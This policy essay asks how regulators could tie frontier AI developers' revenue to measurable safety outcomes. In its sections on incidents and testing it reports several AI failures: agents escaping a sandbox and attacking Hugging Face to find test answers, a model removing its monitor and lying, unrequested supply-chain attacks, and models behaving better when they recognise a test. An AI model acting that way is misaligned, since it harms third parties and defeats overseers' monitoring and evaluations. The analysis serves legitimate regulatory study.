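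Reported incidents are also hard to interpret even when the regulator doesn't charge for them. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring* used incidents that French nuclear stations reported between 2008 and 2015 to separate changes in safety from changes in reporting. More local monitoring led managers to follow the reporting rules more closely, but it did not significantly increase the care they took. Monitoring budgets might rise where a plant already had problems, so the study relied on errors in local governments' budget forecasts, which are less likely to reflect the plant's condition. The finding suggests that a closely monitored plant may report more incidents without being less safe. A regulator that charged for each report could therefore take more money from the plant with better reporting.

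### Direct safety rules

A regulator can require specific precautions in advance rather than rely on the company's fear of losing money. In the trillion-dollar example, it could order the company to adopt the measures that cost $316 million. The order's effect wouldn't depend on how much the company owned, because the company would have to comply before it could operate.

Direct rules still let some excessively risky projects go ahead. The company in the example, after complying, would spend $316 million and expect to pay about $32 million a year in damages. If the project brought in $400 million, the company would go ahead, even though the total cost to society would be $632 million. Shavell points out that safety rules don't make a company bear the harm that remains after it complies. They also depend on the regulator knowing which precautions to require.

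Companies often know more than the regulator about how much harm they could do. *On the optimal use of ex ante regulation and ex post liability* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2004) shows how rules and penalties can work together in this case. The regulator offers a menu of contracts, each with its own safety standard, rewards and penalties, and a court can discover the true scale of the harm after an accident. One contract might combine a strict standard with a small penalty, and another a lenient standard with a much larger penalty if the harm turns out to be severe. A company that knows its site is dangerous then has a reason to choose the strict standard. With the right menu, the regulator can achieve the best possible result.

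This works only if the regulator can verify that the company meets the standard. Hiriart and colleagues found that if it can't, no such menu removes the inefficiency. The regulator then faces the problem in Laffont's model, where it must leave the company enough profit to make a penalty effective. Better inspection is therefore worth paying for even when it doesn't directly prevent any accidents.

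Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet also studied how to inspect a company that can hide both its carelessness and its wealth. In *The Regulator and the Judge*, they considered audits of its precautions before an accident and checks on its assets afterwards, and found both useful. In a later version of the paper, they concluded that inspectors should concentrate on precautions beforehand, when there is still time to correct them, and that after an accident investigators should look only at how much the company can pay. These conclusions come from a model in which money can compensate for the harm. Investigators of a real accident would also want to know what went wrong, so that other companies could avoid it.

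Inspectors can also become too sympathetic to the companies they inspect, which economists call regulatory capture. The NRC may have been too sympathetic at Davis-Besse. *Modeling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare* compared regulation that is open to capture with a system that makes insurers or lenders responsible for the full harm. Either could be better, depending on factors like the cost of precautions and how much they reduce the probability of an accident.

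Splitting the work between agencies may help. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, in *The Public Management of Environmental Risk*, found that having one body inspect a company before an accident and another investigate afterwards makes capture harder and inspections more likely. In their model, the safety regulator has to consider that the investigators may later discover what it overlooked. But if the accident happens once in a thousand years, the investigators will almost never have anything to investigate. To get this protection against rare catastrophes, a regulator would have to give them something to examine more often, such as precursors or the inspectors' files.

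## What can be measured about an AI developer's safety

A regulator can tie a company's income to its safety only if it has something to measure. Ofgem requires an output to be specific, measurable and largely within the company's control. The injury figures at Edison and BP suggest two more requirements: the company should find the measure hard to manipulate, and the measure should have a real connection to the catastrophe that the regulator fears. There are several candidates for frontier AI developers, and none does well on all five points:

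| Measure | Specific | Measurable | Within the developer's control | Hard to manipulate | Linked to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | Partly | Partly | Mostly | No | Yes, if near misses count |
| Misbehaviour in independent tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Plausibly |
| Public safety benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Often weakly |
| Safety spending and staff | No | Partly | Yes | No | Weakly |
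| Security and monitoring controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | For theft and escape |
| Outside ratings | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Uncertain |

### What developers have to report

A count of incidents would be the closest equivalent to a count of power cuts. California's frontier AI law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Since January 2026, their developers have had to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

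- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

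A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions almost word for word. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the safety rules of the European Union's code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models must comply with the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign, and the Commission's enforcement powers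 began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Four kinds of incident | The same four | Disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cyber breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, in the order above |
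| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| What the public sees | Individual reports are exempt from public records law | Individual reports are exempt; anonymous totals from 2028 | Reports go to regulators in confidence |

Three of the four American categories require someone to be hurt or a catastrophe to occur. A regulator that counted them would probably record zero for most developers in most years, and would learn as little from those zeros as from ten years without an explosion. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer, is the only one that resembles a precursor, but the developer has to decide for itself whether a case shows a "materially increased" risk.

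The EU code defines near misses as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers have to report data on them only as part of the background to a serious incident, so the regulator may never learn of a near miss unless a serious incident follows. A nuclear plant, by contrast, has to report a broken backup generator even if nothing else goes wrong.

New York can fine a large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million for its first failure to report an incident and up to $3 million for each later one. The first fine is therefore less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Developers can be fined for failing to report incidents or breaking their promises, but neither American law charges them a set amount for the incident itself.

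### Counting what happened at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a network whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software. The models, which were running as agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision), got out of the network and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, according to OpenAI, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

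This was one of the most serious AI incidents anyone had disclosed, and KQED found that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Nobody was killed or injured. KQED also points to the law's exemption for tests, but that covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that the escape belonged in the fourth category if the models used deception to get around OpenAI's controls. The EU code fits the case better because it lists cyberattacks as serious breaches and doesn't require an injury. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code's reporting criteria are unsettled, which leaves developers some leeway.

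Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it. California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the preceding weeks. If Hugging Face's security had been worse, the attack might have gone undetected, and OpenAI's record for July might have looked better.

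A public count of incidents is really a product of three numbers:

Published incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in a year, detects 30% of them and discloses half of those, so it publishes 15. The next year it improves its controls and monitoring. It has only 60 incidents, detects 80% of them and discloses all the ones it detects, so it publishes 48. Its published count has more than tripled even though its models have become safer and its reporting more honest.

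Disclosure varies at least as much as detection. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for describing cases where its models behaved in unexpected or worrying ways, along with six reports covering the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting such problems internally. Two months later, the California complaint stated that OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

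Different definitions or a longer period for the 80 could explain the gap between 6 and 80, and many of the 80 may have been trivial, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI hid serious incidents. Nobody outside the company can check, because the state says OpenAI has not given it the details. *California AG Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and told the affected organisations. No court has yet tested either account. Agents' access to a Medicare portal was also disclosed only after a delay, so any count of incidents made in the meantime would have missed it.

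A regulator can't safely infer anything from a developer's silence either. In July, KQED listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers as having revealed no comparable events, and warned that this did not mean there had been none. By November, NPR had reported that Meta had also found its systems hacking into places they shouldn't. If a regulator had paid a bonus for a clean record in July, Meta would have been eligible, but OpenAI and Anthropic would not, because they had disclosed such failures.

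### One incident or seven hundred

Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) summarises the complaint's account of the attack, in which about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 went further. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions. The state's lawyers treat this as a single incident. A penalty of $1 million per incident would therefore cost OpenAI $1 million, while a penalty of $1 million for each agent that went further would cost it about $700 million. The EU code lets developers combine similar incidents in one report if they happen close together. This is a sensible way to save paperwork, but it would make the number of reports an unreliable measure of the number of incidents.

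The state has also described its total in several ways. The complaint says OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times. The attorney general's office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", and in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* the attorney general calls it one of 80 known incidents. An agent that ignores an instruction to stop is out of control even if it hasn't attacked anyone, so these descriptions could cover quite different events.

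Some experts would not call the Hugging Face attack a loss of control. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She argued that such language confuses autonomy with a badly specified goal, in a task the models were told to do and given the means to carry out. Her point about the cause is reasonable, and the attorney general also rejects talk of rogue machines and blames OpenAI's decisions. But a regulator worried about catastrophe has good reason to count the event under either description, since a badly specified goal could also cause enormous damage.

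On 16 October 2026, three American agencies proposed a common definition of an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence). As reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, the term means one or more agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has set. This is a better basis for counting than SB 53's categories because it includes incidents that injure nobody and counts a swarm of agents as one incident. The definition doesn't specify which actions are "significant", and the guidance is voluntary. Senators have introduced a bill, S. 5601, that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report within 72 hours any security incident that poses an acute risk to national security, but it hasn't passed.

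An AI regulator would need to adjust even a perfect count of incidents for the amount of agent activity, because a developer that runs ten times as many agents will probably have more incidents. It could count incidents per million hours of agent activity, much as the NRC adjusts its count of emergency shutdowns for a reactor's operating hours, but it would also have to audit the agent hours.

Escapes from test networks, unlike cut fingers at a refinery, are plausibly precursors of something worse, but it is hard to estimate how much worse. The NRC's risk models rely on long records of how often pumps and generators fail. No similar records exist for what 700 escaped agents would have done if nobody had stopped them, so a charge based on the expected harm would rest mostly on guesswork.

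### Watching models in controlled tests

Deliberate tests avoid some of these problems. The tester decides what situations the model faces, records everything it does, and doesn't rely on the developer to volunteer the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026. A regulator could count this as misbehaviour in about 8% of runs or as about 16 unsanctioned actions per 100 runs. Counting runs is probably better, because a model that has taken one unsanctioned action may be more likely to take another in the same run.

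With so few cases, the true rate in those tests could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. If the next model misbehaved in 5 runs out of 122, the apparent halving could easily be luck, though its developer would want credit for it. The tester would need roughly 550 runs of each model to have a good chance of confirming a real fall from 8% to 4%. That is far easier than waiting 3,000 company-years for evidence about catastrophes. The 550 figure holds only if the runs are reasonably independent, since repeating one scenario 550 times would reveal much less than running 550 different ones.

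AISI also compared how often two OpenAI models carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, in a fully simulated environment. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for it and the targets were outside its assignment. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off.

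Because the test was run without filters, it shows a regulator what the model tends to do if its other protections fail. A test with filters would come closer to showing what happens when customers use the product. Paying a developer only on results with filters might lead it to neglect the model's underlying behaviour, while paying it only on results without them would give it no credit for good filters.

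The comparison also mixes willingness with skill:

Completed attacks = share of runs in which the model tries × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs. If about 16% of Sol's attempts and 73% of Astra's succeeded, that would produce the 6.3% and 29.2% results. Astra would then be better at attacking than Sol but no more inclined to do it. This would hardly make Astra less worrying for the public, because a competent attacker does more harm than an incompetent one. But a regulator that wants to reward better training should count attempts as well as completed attacks. Otherwise, a developer could make its models much less willing to attack and still get a worse score because they had become more skilled.

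Scoring choices can change a result even when everyone agrees on what happened. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs, and did not consider them robust.

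Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 properly, fails 30, and gets the right answer on the other 20 by exploiting a flaw in the test. Its success rate is 50% if the tester counts those 20 as failures, 70% if it counts them as successes, and 62.5% if it leaves them out. There are arguments for each choice. A safety test raises the same kind of question when a model attempts something forbidden and a broken tool stops it. Researchers can publish all three figures and explain them, but a regulator that pays for results has to choose one scoring method in advance, which gives the developer a reason to argue for the most favourable one.

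### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a power line, might behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify which came from tests. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. Much more capable models have appeared since then, so the best current ones are more likely to score above 0.83 than below it.

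*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that recognising a test affected a model's behaviour. Researchers from OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to consider a set of rules against deception before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate at which it secretly broke rules fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to reason that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this reasoning itself reduced the rate of secret rule-breaking. The training may well have helped, but some of the improvement might not carry over to real use.

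Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations it believes are real and in 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%, or 5.6%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, its measured rate is 2.9%. The developer has nearly halved its score without changing how the model treats customers. Volkswagen's engineers achieved something similar by deliberately writing software that detected emissions tests on diesel cars. An AI developer could do it by accident, by training its models until they do well on tests.

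Models that recognise a test don't always behave well, either. The models that attacked Hugging Face apparently recognised that they were being tested, and attacked to get a high score. Testers therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is always higher than the measured rate.

The EU code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming on it. The code also requires developers to show that their results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, for instance by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. These requirements are useful for a report that an expert will read and question, but they are harder to reduce to a number that determines a payment, because two experts could easily disagree about whether a test was realistic enough.

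### Safety scores that rise with capability

Many published safety tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined whether these benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They gave dozens of models various ordinary capability tests and calculated the weighted average of the scores that best captured the differences between the models. Then they checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with that average.

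Scores on many safety tests, including widely used tests of truthfulness and moral judgment, closely followed models' general ability. If the correlation is 0.9, general ability accounts for 81% of the variation in safety scores. A developer could then expect to improve its score just by training the bigger model it already planned. Resistance to users who try to trick a model into giving harmful answers was less closely correlated with ability, so it is a better candidate for measuring separate effort on safety.

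A benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may really give fewer false answers, which benefits their users. But paying developers for that improvement would resemble rewarding a utility for meeting a target it would have met without trying. Some benchmarks have the opposite problem. A more capable model generally looks more dangerous on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, so a penalty based on those tests would penalize developers for capability even if they had added excellent safeguards.

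A regulator could try to subtract the effect of capability from safety scores. If models of similar capability typically score 70 on a safety benchmark and a developer's model scores 74, the developer would get credit for 4 points. But the developer would get more credit if its model scored lower on the capability tests, because the expected safety score would then be lower. The regulator would have to prevent developers from deliberately doing poorly on capability tests to get more safety credit.

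Later work raises doubts about benchmarks in general. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Many tried to measure abstract qualities that had no clear or agreed definition. The questions in public benchmarks can also end up in the training data, whether or not the developer intends it. Secret tests run by an outside body reduce this risk, but a developer that loses money because of its result on a secret test will understandably want to see the questions.

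### Spending, staff and security controls

Inputs are the easiest measure for a developer to control. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised to invest "significantly more" in its ability to intervene when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public* (2026). The phrase has no baseline, amount or date, so nobody could determine whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

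A numerical commitment can still fall short. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported for Fortune that the team doing this work never received anything close to that, according to people familiar with the work. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of its computing power as the total grew, falling to 2% if the total grew tenfold.

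A regulator would also have to decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do harm but also more useful to paying customers. A company that got credit for safety staff could reclassify engineers without changing their work. And as with the gas companies' budgets, measuring how much a developer spends wouldn't show whether it spent the money well.

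Security controls are more promising because an inspector can check whether they exist and work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a RAND study, identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and sets out five levels of protection. The EU code describes one class of attacker as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and start with no access to the company. A regulator could hire or simulate such a team and see how far it got. The result would be good evidence of how well the developer can prevent theft, but very little evidence of whether the model itself behaves well.

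A regulator could also measure the share of agent activity that a developer monitors, or how long the developer takes to stop an agent that leaves its permitted network. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important. The American agencies' October guidance recommends testing such controls before relying on them, and sending agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway. An inspector could stage a harmless escape without warning and time the response. Unlike a gas regulator timing responses to reported leaks, the inspector would know when the escape began, so a developer that failed to notice it would get a bad result instead of a clean record.

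Developers could still game these measures by monitoring a lot of activity superficially, or by preparing for the kinds of escape that inspectors usually stage. The measures also cover only some routes to catastrophe. Good containment would not help if a developer released a model that gave ordinary customers expert assistance with a biological weapon.

### Ratings by outsiders

A rating can cover things that are hard to count, such as whether managers listen to staff who raise concerns. The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI. In the summer 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven companies using 33 indicators, and the highest grade was a C+. According to KQED, the index now covers nine companies, and its latest edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened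 or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain limits.

That finding is useful because anyone can compare the old promise with the new one. An overall grade involves more judgment, and raters don't always agree. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute ranked Google DeepMind well above Meta, while SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, put Meta slightly ahead. The two ratings cover different things, so both could be right, but a regulator would have had to decide which company deserved the reward.

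Raters also rely heavily on what companies publish or choose to tell them. A company can improve its grade by writing better documents, whether or not they reflect what its engineers do. Tying payments to grades would probably make this worse. The NRC's chairman objected to bonuses based on his agency's own plant ratings, even though its inspectors could enter the plants. An advocacy group's raters don't have that access, and companies would question the neutrality of an organisation that wants them to slow down.

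### Can the targets stay still?

Despite these problems, standard measures are emerging. California and New York use the same definitions of an incident, and New York can let developers satisfy its reporting rule by meeting an equivalent federal one. The October guidance gave developers a definition that fits the incidents they are having. The EU code requires evaluations to be accurate, reproducible and relevant to the outside world, and explains how developers can show that they are. AISI has run the same simulation on successive models, and a useful series of measurements starts this way. Electricity regulators have used rewards and penalties for decades, although they never fully agreed on how long a power cut has to last before it counts.

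The experts who drafted the EU code decided against setting numerical targets. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, strengthened the reporting commitments instead, and stated that such indicators should not be expected in the final version. After finishing the code, the chairs who had led the drafting recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, and allowing emergency updates in exceptional cases. They also warned that one of the AI Act's thresholds, 10²⁵ training operations, covered a handful of models when the law passed but might cover hundreds within a few years.

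A utility's reliability target is typically based on three to five years of results from largely the same network. AI models change much faster. OpenAI began releasing Astra about three months after METR published its figures for Sol, and the two models' results on AISI's simulation differ by a factor of more than four, so their average would not accurately describe either model. Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks are not long enough to test the best models.

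Some measures, however, should stay useful longer than others. If a regulator limits unsanctioned actions to 5% of runs, the limit will mean something different whenever the model or the test changes. A requirement that the developer notice and stop a staged escape within an hour can apply unchanged to every new model, although inspectors will have to keep inventing new escapes.

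## Payments that could be tied to an AI developer's safety

A regulator can use a safety measure in ratemaking only if it can change how much money the company receives. Ofgem can take £1 million from Cadent because it decides what Cadent may charge, and households in Cadent's area can't switch to another gas network. AI developers set their own prices, and their customers can usually try a competitor the same day.

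### What a regulator could adjust

A government could give AI developers a utility-style charter, under which a commission would cap their prices and adjust the caps based on safety. This would work badly in a competitive market. If a developer charges $10 for a service under a cap of $15, lowering the cap to $12 as a penalty costs it nothing. Lowering the cap to $8 costs it money, but also makes the less safe product cheaper and may bring it more customers. Raising the cap would not reward a developer if competitors' prices already kept it from charging more.

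Other payments don't depend on controlling prices:

| What could change | Who would change it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on revenue or computing power | Tax authority or safety regulator | Probably needs a new law |
| Public contracts | Government buyers | Covers only the government's share of sales |
| Insurance premiums | Insurers | Insurers must be able to judge a developer's care |
| Liability protection | Legislators | Worth little to a company that couldn't pay for the harm anyway |
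| Executive pay | Company boards, under a regulator's conditions | Small beside executives' shareholdings |

A levy is the closest substitute for a utility's revenue adjustment. At a rate of 2%, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay $400 million, and the regulator could raise or lower the rate according to the developer's safety results. But revenue is a poor measure of some risks. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in an internal test, not serving customers. A levy on computing power would cover such models, though developers would also pay it on the computing power they use for safety tests.

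Governments can tie payment to safety in their own contracts without regulating the whole industry. If a government buys $1 billion of services a year from a developer and holds back 5% until the developer has shown its safety records, $50 million is at stake. The threat to withhold payment is less convincing if agencies depend on the developer's model.

Liability protection could be modeled on California's wildfire law, which puts utilities with a safety certificate in a better legal position after a fire. This protection is worth little to a company if the damage from a catastrophe would exceed its assets. In the earlier example, a company with $100 billion in assets had expected liability payments of at most $100 million a year, so even complete immunity would be worth no more than that. With that immunity in place, victims of a catastrophe would lose a claim to as much as $100 billion.

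Bonuses are easier to change, but executives often own shares too. An executive with $500 million in shares gains $50 million if a rushed release raises the price by 10%, more than enough to offset losing a $5 million safety bonus.

### Calls to treat AI as a public utility

People who want to treat AI as a utility have usually had aims other than tying payments to safety. Latitude Media's *The case for AI as a public utility* is a sponsored opinion piece by Raghu Madabushi, an investment director at National Grid Partners, which invests in energy start-ups. Madabushi compares data centres to early power stations because both are expensive to build and strain the grid. A few large technology companies also control much of the computing power, data and algorithms, which raises worries about monopoly and unequal access.

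The article mostly proposes public investment, with governments owning some data centres and developing some models alongside private companies. Madabushi warns against copying utility regulation directly, because AI changes faster than electricity supply and smaller companies can still compete. The article calls for standards but doesn't tie any payment to safety results.

Safety is more prominent in *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, from the American socialist magazine Jacobin. The article cites reports of models deceiving people and OpenAI's April 2025 warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. It argues that the large models underlying AI products resemble electric infrastructure closely enough to justify similar regulation. It also calls for a public jobs programme for workers displaced by AI.

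Dangerous capabilities are a good reason to supervise developers, but not in themselves a reason to control their prices. Aircraft can be dangerous too, and safety regulators approve their designs without setting their prices. Price control makes more sense for a natural monopoly. If AI ever becomes one, a commission could use the methods in the earlier sections, but it would still have to choose the safety targets. Public ownership wouldn't solve this either, because taxpayers would pay any penalties.

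### Charging for harm after it happens

The most direct form of payment by results would charge a developer an amount equal to the harm its model does to others. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether such a tax would lead a developer to make the right decision about releasing a model.

In their theory, a single developer can offer its product to some or all of the population, then release it fully or withdraw it depending on what happens. Suppose each user would pay $100. Society expects the product to cause $150 of harm to other people per user, but the developer expects only $60. (This example ignores the small part of the harm that the developer suffers.) On society's estimate, the developer should not release the product. But even if the law makes the developer pay for the actual harm, it expects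 to earn $40 per user, so it goes ahead.

The charge works if the developer and society agree about the harm. It fails if the developer is more optimistic, and a developer that expects no harm will always want to release. Guerreiro and colleagues show that it also fails if the developer can't lose more than its revenue, even when everyone agrees about the risks. This is a version of the judgment-proof problem.

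The regulator could instead charge the $150 it expects, before any harm occurs. This would stop the full release but could encourage too much testing. An optimistic developer thinks that a trial will probably lead to approval, so it wants a bigger trial. In the model, a trial with μ users has a (μ/κ)^α chance of revealing the risks, where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of an answer. A smaller α means that small trials are more informative. The best number of users is

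μ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ. N is the population. Λ is the expected later benefit per person from learning about the risks, adjusted for the delay, divided by the net cost of including one more person in the trial.

With a population of 100 million, κ of 1 million, α of 0.5 and Λ of 0.01, the best trial has 250,000 users and a 50% chance of producing an answer. If the developer expects the benefit of learning to be 50% larger, it will want about 560,000 users. The regulator could correct the charge for this optimism if it knew what each developer believed, but developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they were to lower their charges.

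Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the size of the trial directly and using the results to decide whether to approve the product. In their model, this gives the best outcome regardless of what the developer believes or how little it can pay. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has similarly let companies try new products on limited groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators now have such schemes.

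Payments can work like a permission requirement, because a large enough penalty amounts to a ban. As the paper notes, a tax that takes all the revenue of any developer that departs from the approved plan would have the same effect as the plan itself.

"Best" here also means best by society's estimate, so if the developer was right about the $60, the regulator has blocked a product worth $40 per user. In the economic model, withdrawing a product ends the harm, but that isn't true once people have downloaded an AI model's weights. The economic model also treats the danger of a trial as growing with its number of users. AI agents can escape from a test network before the product has any users, and requiring permission before release would come too late to prevent that.

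### Paying the people who check

A government could also pay other companies to check the developers. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets targets for safety results and licenses private regulators, and each AI company must hire one. The regulators would compete to find better ways of checking. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studied how the government should pay them.

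In a model by Bova and colleagues, good checking costs a private regulator more than poor checking, and the government can't tell which it is getting. AI companies can tell, and they decide how careful to be after seeing how well their regulator checks. The researchers compared a "bounty" incentive, paid for each unsafe company the regulator catches, with a "vigilant" incentive, which the regulator keeps unless it misses unsafe behaviour.

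The next table uses their main example. Good checking costs 1 more than poor checking and detects 60% of unsafe companies, while poor checking detects none. The government's payment is 1.2. Each figure is the private regulator's profit:

| AI companies' behaviour | Bounty, good checks | Bounty, poor checks | Withdrawable payment, good checks | Withdrawable payment, poor checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
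| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if checks are good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. With a bounty, a regulator that checks well deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it has nobody to catch. It then loses 1, so it stops checking, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues warn that such regulators would give only "a false impression of safety". Raising the bounty doesn't help, because the regulator never collects it when companies behave safely. With the withdrawable payment, the same regulator earns 0.2 if it checks well and nothing if it checks poorly.

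The payment has to satisfy

Payment > extra cost of good checks ÷ (1 − p²)

where p is the detection rate of a regulator that checks poorly. If p is zero, anything above 1 is enough. If p is 50%, the payment must be above 1.33, because even a lazy regulator will sometimes keep its money.

As the top row shows, a regulator earns more by checking poorly when companies are always safe, and nobody notices until a company becomes unsafe. This complacency was one reason some regulators still checked poorly in simulations by Bova and colleagues.

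The scheme also relies on the government finding failures that the private regulators missed. If it finds only a fifth of them, a lazy regulator would keep 80% of its payments on average, and the payment would have to be above 5 instead of 1 to make good checking worthwhile. If nobody discovers a failure until it causes a catastrophe, the incentive almost disappears. The government would therefore need its own expert inspectors, even with a private market.

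Bova and colleagues prefer the market to direct government checks mainly because it causes less over-regulation, which means slowing companies when the risk is low enough to be worth taking. But a government regulator with the same detection rate was better at preventing dangerous behaviour. They also found that over-regulation matters little when AI could do enough harm to outsiders. Their results therefore give less support to the private market for catastrophic risks than the main comparison suggests.

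### Rewards and penalties in a race

Developers may also take risks because they fear losing to a competitor. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between developers. A careful developer moves at speed 1. A careless one moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

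If everyone is careless, the developers together earn s × (1 − p) for every 1 they would earn by being careful. They are therefore better off careful if

p > 1 − 1/s

But a careful developer shares the prize with a careful rival and gets nothing against a careless one. If it is equally likely to meet either, carelessness is the better choice for it unless

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. If the risk is between these limits, developers would all be better off if everyone were careful, but each has a reason to be careless. At a risk of 50%, for instance, a race in which everyone is careless is worth a quarter less than one in which everyone is careful, but an individual developer still expects more than twice as much from being careless as from being careful.

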